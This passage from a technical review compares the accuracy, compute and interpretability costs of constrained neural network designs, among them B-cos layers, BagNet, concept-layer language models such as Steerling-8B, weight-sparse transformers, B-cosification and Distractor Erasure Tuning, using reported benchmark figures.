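Loss of accuracy is the easiest drawback to compare, because several designs have versions trained on ImageNet. The first four rows of the table come from Hesse and colleagues, and the rest come from Gairola and colleagues, who kept the backbone fixed and changed only the head.

| Constraint | Network | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
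|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| No batch normalisation or biases | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| B-cos layers throughout | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Features limited to 33-pixel patches (BagNet-33) | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 64.2% |
| Head trained with binary cross-entropy | Frozen vision transformer (DINO) | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Three-layer B-cos head instead of a linear head | Frozen ResNet-50 (DINO) | 70.6% | 73.1% |
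| Three-layer B-cos head instead of a linear head | Frozen ResNet-50 (MoCov2) | 66.9% | 71.3% |

The B-cos heads seem to improve accuracy, but they are also deeper than the linear heads, and deeper ordinary heads improved accuracy too. Isolating the constraint's effect on accuracy would require comparing B-cos and ordinary heads of the same depth.

Differences in training can also distort the measured loss of accuracy. When Hesse and colleagues trained their networks for another 30 epochs (passes through the data) on images with missing patches, BagNet-33's accuracy rose to 68.4% and the ordinary ResNet-50's to 76.9%, which narrowed the gap from 11.9 to about 8.5 percentage points. The network without biases didn't benefit, so its gap with the ResNet-50 grew from 2.6 to 3.6 points.

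The table omits part-based and concept designs because they mostly report results on bird photographs, with different backbones. Sum-of-Parts, for example, reaches 80.5% but has no unconstrained version to compare with, whereas Tomczyk and colleagues directly measured a 0.7-point loss in accuracy from isolating parts. The most accurate version of pixel-grounded prototypes loses its guarantee about location, and FaCT's concept layer slightly reduces accuracy.

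### More accurate networks, worse attributions

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's ImageNet accuracy against the IDSDS of the attribution method that suited it best, and found that more accurate networks tended to score lower. They call this the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they give no correlation coefficient and plotted only a small number of networks.

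Some ways of gaining accuracy hurt attributions less than others. A ResNet-50 with wider layers reached 78.5% accuracy, about the same as the much deeper ResNet-152 (78.3%), but its IDSDS fell less. Depth may do more harm because deeper networks rely more on combinations of distant parts of the image.

Other changes largely avoid the trade-off. Removing batch normalisation lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and switching to B-cos layers by 0.2, and both came with higher IDSDS scores. BagNet-33 had by far the highest score, but its accuracy was almost 12 points lower. The trade-off is therefore a tendency among existing networks and doesn't determine how much a new constraint will reduce accuracy.

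### What happens to the cost as language models grow?

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs asked whether a concept layer becomes more expensive with scale. They trained models that predict the next token and diffusion models, which restore masked tokens. Each kind came with and without a concept layer, and training compute varied about a thousandfold. For each amount of compute C, they tried several model sizes, estimated the lowest loss L* that any size could reach, and fitted a power law:

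$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α was −0.060 for the ordinary next-token models and −0.070 with the concept layer. For the diffusion models, adding the layer changed it from −0.053 to −0.072. Madsen and colleagues call this a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

The offset is in the exponent, however, so the gap in loss changes with compute. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept models' loss relative to that of the ordinary models by about 2% for next-token prediction and 4% for diffusion. If this continued, the concept models would eventually predict text better than the ordinary ones.

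Madsen and colleagues say the curves are probably too steep because they used the same concept library at every size. The concept layer therefore held about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B, which handicapped the smallest models and exaggerated the improvement with size. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty does not grow with size over the tested range, but the size of the penalty at eight billion parameters remains uncertain.

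The four interpretability measures improved with compute, but some less predictably than others. One of them measures the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, and lower is better. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit that took model size and training data into account separately. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests.

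### Do the two findings conflict?

Hesse and colleagues compared different image classifiers, while Guide Labs scaled up a single language model design. Their measures also differ, since IDSDS tests attributions to the input and the four Guide Labs measures concern only the concept layer.

Both findings can be true, because as a language model grows, its concept layer might become easier to read while the free backbone below becomes harder to explain. The result on deeper ResNets makes this plausible, but evidence from image networks alone can't establish it for transformers. Some of the improvement at Guide Labs would also be expected from any larger model, since more capable models are better at predicting concept labels.

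Both teams also had a stake in their results. Hesse and colleagues had earlier proposed removing biases, and bias-free networks did well on the test the team designed. But the team also tested many methods and networks by others. Guide Labs evaluated its own product with measures chosen to match the product's design.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did find a trade-off when they removed the residual, the part of the hidden state that the concepts don't capture, from a smaller model. This sent the entire prediction through the concept layer, but the model lost so much capability that they decided to keep the residual.

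### Steerling-8B's benchmark gap

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

Madsen and colleagues point out that the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B. They also trace some of its weaknesses to choices unrelated to the concept layer. Only just over 100 billion of the 1.24 trillion training tokens were mathematics or code. The masking schedule also hid too much text late in training, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Further training with a gentler schedule and better data raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. There is no ordinary eight-billion-parameter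 model trained in the same way to compare with, so it remains unknown how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

Pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Guide Labs also had to build its concept library and label more than a trillion tokens with it. The scaling comparison includes the computation inside the models but not this preparation.

### Why weight-sparse models are so expensive

Setting almost all of a transformer's weights to zero takes far more compute than adding a concept layer. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, so they can't easily skip the zeros when the few non-zero weights are scattered across a matrix. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

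Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Finding the circuits takes additional computation. Gao and colleagues ran the pruning procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune its settings. At that rate, their 20 tasks would require 5,120 runs per model.

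They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. As one way to use less computation, they suggest training a sparse model, linked to a dense one by bridges, on a narrow set of important behaviours such as deception or refusal. Draye and colleagues also avoid training from scratch by adding sparse attention to existing models, but this leaves the other weights dense.

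### What constrained networks can't do

A limit on the receptive field can make some tasks impossible, however long the network trains. Suppose an image has one shape on the left and one on the right, each either a circle or a square, and the network must decide whether they match. BagNet adds up evidence from small windows, none of which contains both shapes. If the left shape contributes l and the right shape contributes r, the four possible logits satisfy

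$$(l_{\text{circle}} + r_{\text{circle}}) + (l_{\text{square}} + r_{\text{square}}) = (l_{\text{circle}} + r_{\text{square}}) + (l_{\text{square}} + r_{\text{circle}})$$

The left side is the total for the two matching images, and the right side is the total for the two non-matching ones. Since the totals are equal, no threshold has both matching images above it and both non-matching images below it. ImageNet classes rarely depend on comparisons like this, which is partly why BagNet does as well as it does on ImageNet. Its 12-point loss there is a poor estimate of how much accuracy it would lose on other tasks.

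Concept layers are inflexible in a different way, because someone has to choose the concepts before training. The concepts in Guide Labs' library mostly describe what a passage is about. A user who wants to know which step of an argument led to an answer may find no named concept for that step, and adding one would require new labels and more training.

Even the available concepts may not support every use. When Guide Labs first tried to steer Steerling-8B by adding concept vectors to its hidden states, about a third of the tested concepts did not become active at any strength. The model had not encountered such additions in training. Guide Labs then labelled individual tokens and trained the model to respond to added concepts, which improved steering with almost no effect on benchmarks. To meet the earlier condition of validity, developers may therefore have to train for each kind of intervention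 they want users to make.

Constraints can also limit which explanation methods work well. In the 2024 benchmark, integrated gradients usually worked best on networks with low IDSDS scores, and Grad-CAM or a close variant usually worked best on those with higher scores. In the text experiments, converting networks to use B-cos layers helped some post hoc methods and hurt others. An organisation that changes its architecture may therefore need to change its explanation method too and repeat the tests.

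### Converting a trained network to B-cos layers

Many organisations already have a trained network and don't want to pay to train another. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert an existing network into a B-cos network by reusing its weights. An ordinary ReLU network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases, so much of the conversion leaves the computation unchanged.

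B-cos image networks take six colour channels: red, green, blue and the inverse of each. Standard preprocessing centres every channel on its mean, so an inverse channel becomes the negative of the original. The conversion halves each weight w in the first layer and gives the inverse channel the same weight with the opposite sign. For a centred pixel value s, the sum is the same as before:

$$\tfrac{w}{2}\,s + \left(-\tfrac{w}{2}\right)(-s) = w\,s$$

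Arya and colleagues then change the network by setting B to 2, deleting the biases and training it again for up to 90 epochs. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for some of their 12 networks. The last column gives the epoch at which the converted network matched a B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epochs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
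| ResNet-50, standard weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| ViT-L with a convolutional first stage | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | Not reached |

On average, converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached the same accuracy as them 5.2 times faster. The speed comparison excludes the training of the original network, which is reasonable only if that network already exists.

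Five of the 12 converted networks also beat their originals, but they had received extra training. The improved ResNet-50, which had originally been trained for longer and on more varied images, lost 3.6 points of accuracy when converted. Converting a strong model may therefore reduce accuracy by much more than the 0.2-point gap in the first table.

Deleting the biases did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. A ResNet-18 converted with its biases reached 71.2% accuracy and a localisation score of 47.2%, while the version without them reached 71.5% and 87.6%. Removing biases therefore need not cause the large loss seen in the bias-free ResNet-50.

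The converted networks have the usual B-cos guarantee that contributions add up to the logit, and their maps were about as well localised as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. These tests don't show whether the maps predict the effects of deleting parts of the image. The conversion drops the original requirement that weight vectors have length 1, which was meant to make units align with their inputs. Arya and colleagues note that normalisation after a layer cancels the effect of its weights' length, so this requirement may matter less than the original argument suggested.

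They also converted CLIP, the model that matches images with text, by training a B-cos version to reproduce its image representations. The map for a full image representation was diffuse. They got much sharper maps by giving more weight to the parts of the representation that best matched the text. But those maps explain a reweighted score, so their sharpness is not evidence that they are more faithful to the score CLIP normally computes.

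### Training a network to ignore what it doesn't need

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) keeps the architecture and changes only the weights. Its method, Distractor Erasure Tuning, copies a trained network and searches for the smallest part of each image that is enough for the copy to give the same output.

A mask m marks the pixels to keep, and a uniform colour q, close to the dataset's average, covers the rest. The resulting image is

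$$x_s = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot q$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The method alternates between two steps. First, it holds the copy f_v fixed and shrinks the masks, with a penalty if the output changes:

$$\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|f_v(x) - f_v(x_s)\|_1$$

Then it holds the masks fixed and trains the copy to give the same output for the full and masked images while staying close to the original network f_b:

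$$\|f_v(x) - f_v(x_s)\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1$$

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. After each round, the method turns the mask values into zeros and ones and keeps fewer pixels.

The copies agreed with the original networks on 99.5% to 100% of predictions, so they lost very little accuracy. However, the procedure needs the full training set and a separate mask for every image. The experiments used a ResNet-18 on three fairly simple tasks.

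The strongest evidence comes from chest X-rays. Bhalla and colleagues added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image and trained a network to detect pneumonia. Moving the patch to the images with pneumonia reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that the network relied on the patch. The masks had an overlap score of 0.821 with the patch on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the best of four gradient-based methods and 0 for Grad-CAM.

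On images of digits among smaller distracting digits, the overlap was 0.461, against 0.389 for the best alternative. This result is harder to interpret because the reference answer included every pixel of the main digit. A network may recognise a 7 from its corner alone, and a faithful mask would then be smaller than the reference.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that the ideal masks recover the informative part of an image if the network predicts as well as the data allow, the network tolerates the chosen colour in uninformative regions, and the image contains no redundant evidence. Ordinary photographs often violate the last condition, since either the head or the wing may be enough to identify a bird.

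Nearly identical predictions also don't prove that the copy works the same way as the original, because training rewards the copy for ignoring regions that the original may have used. The shape of a mask could reveal the class too, as in the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, so the copy might rely partly on the mask's outline instead of the visible pixels.

The copy has one advantage if the original network's gradients are misleading. Bhalla and colleagues trained some networks to produce gradients that pointed to an irrelevant corner of the image. This made gradient-based explanations much worse but changed the masks little.

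B-cosification and Distractor Erasure Tuning both produce a new network and explain that one, so an organisation would have to deploy the new network for the explanations to apply to its decisions. A B-cos network produces its explanation map along with the prediction, whereas Distractor Erasure Tuning has to search for a mask for each new image.
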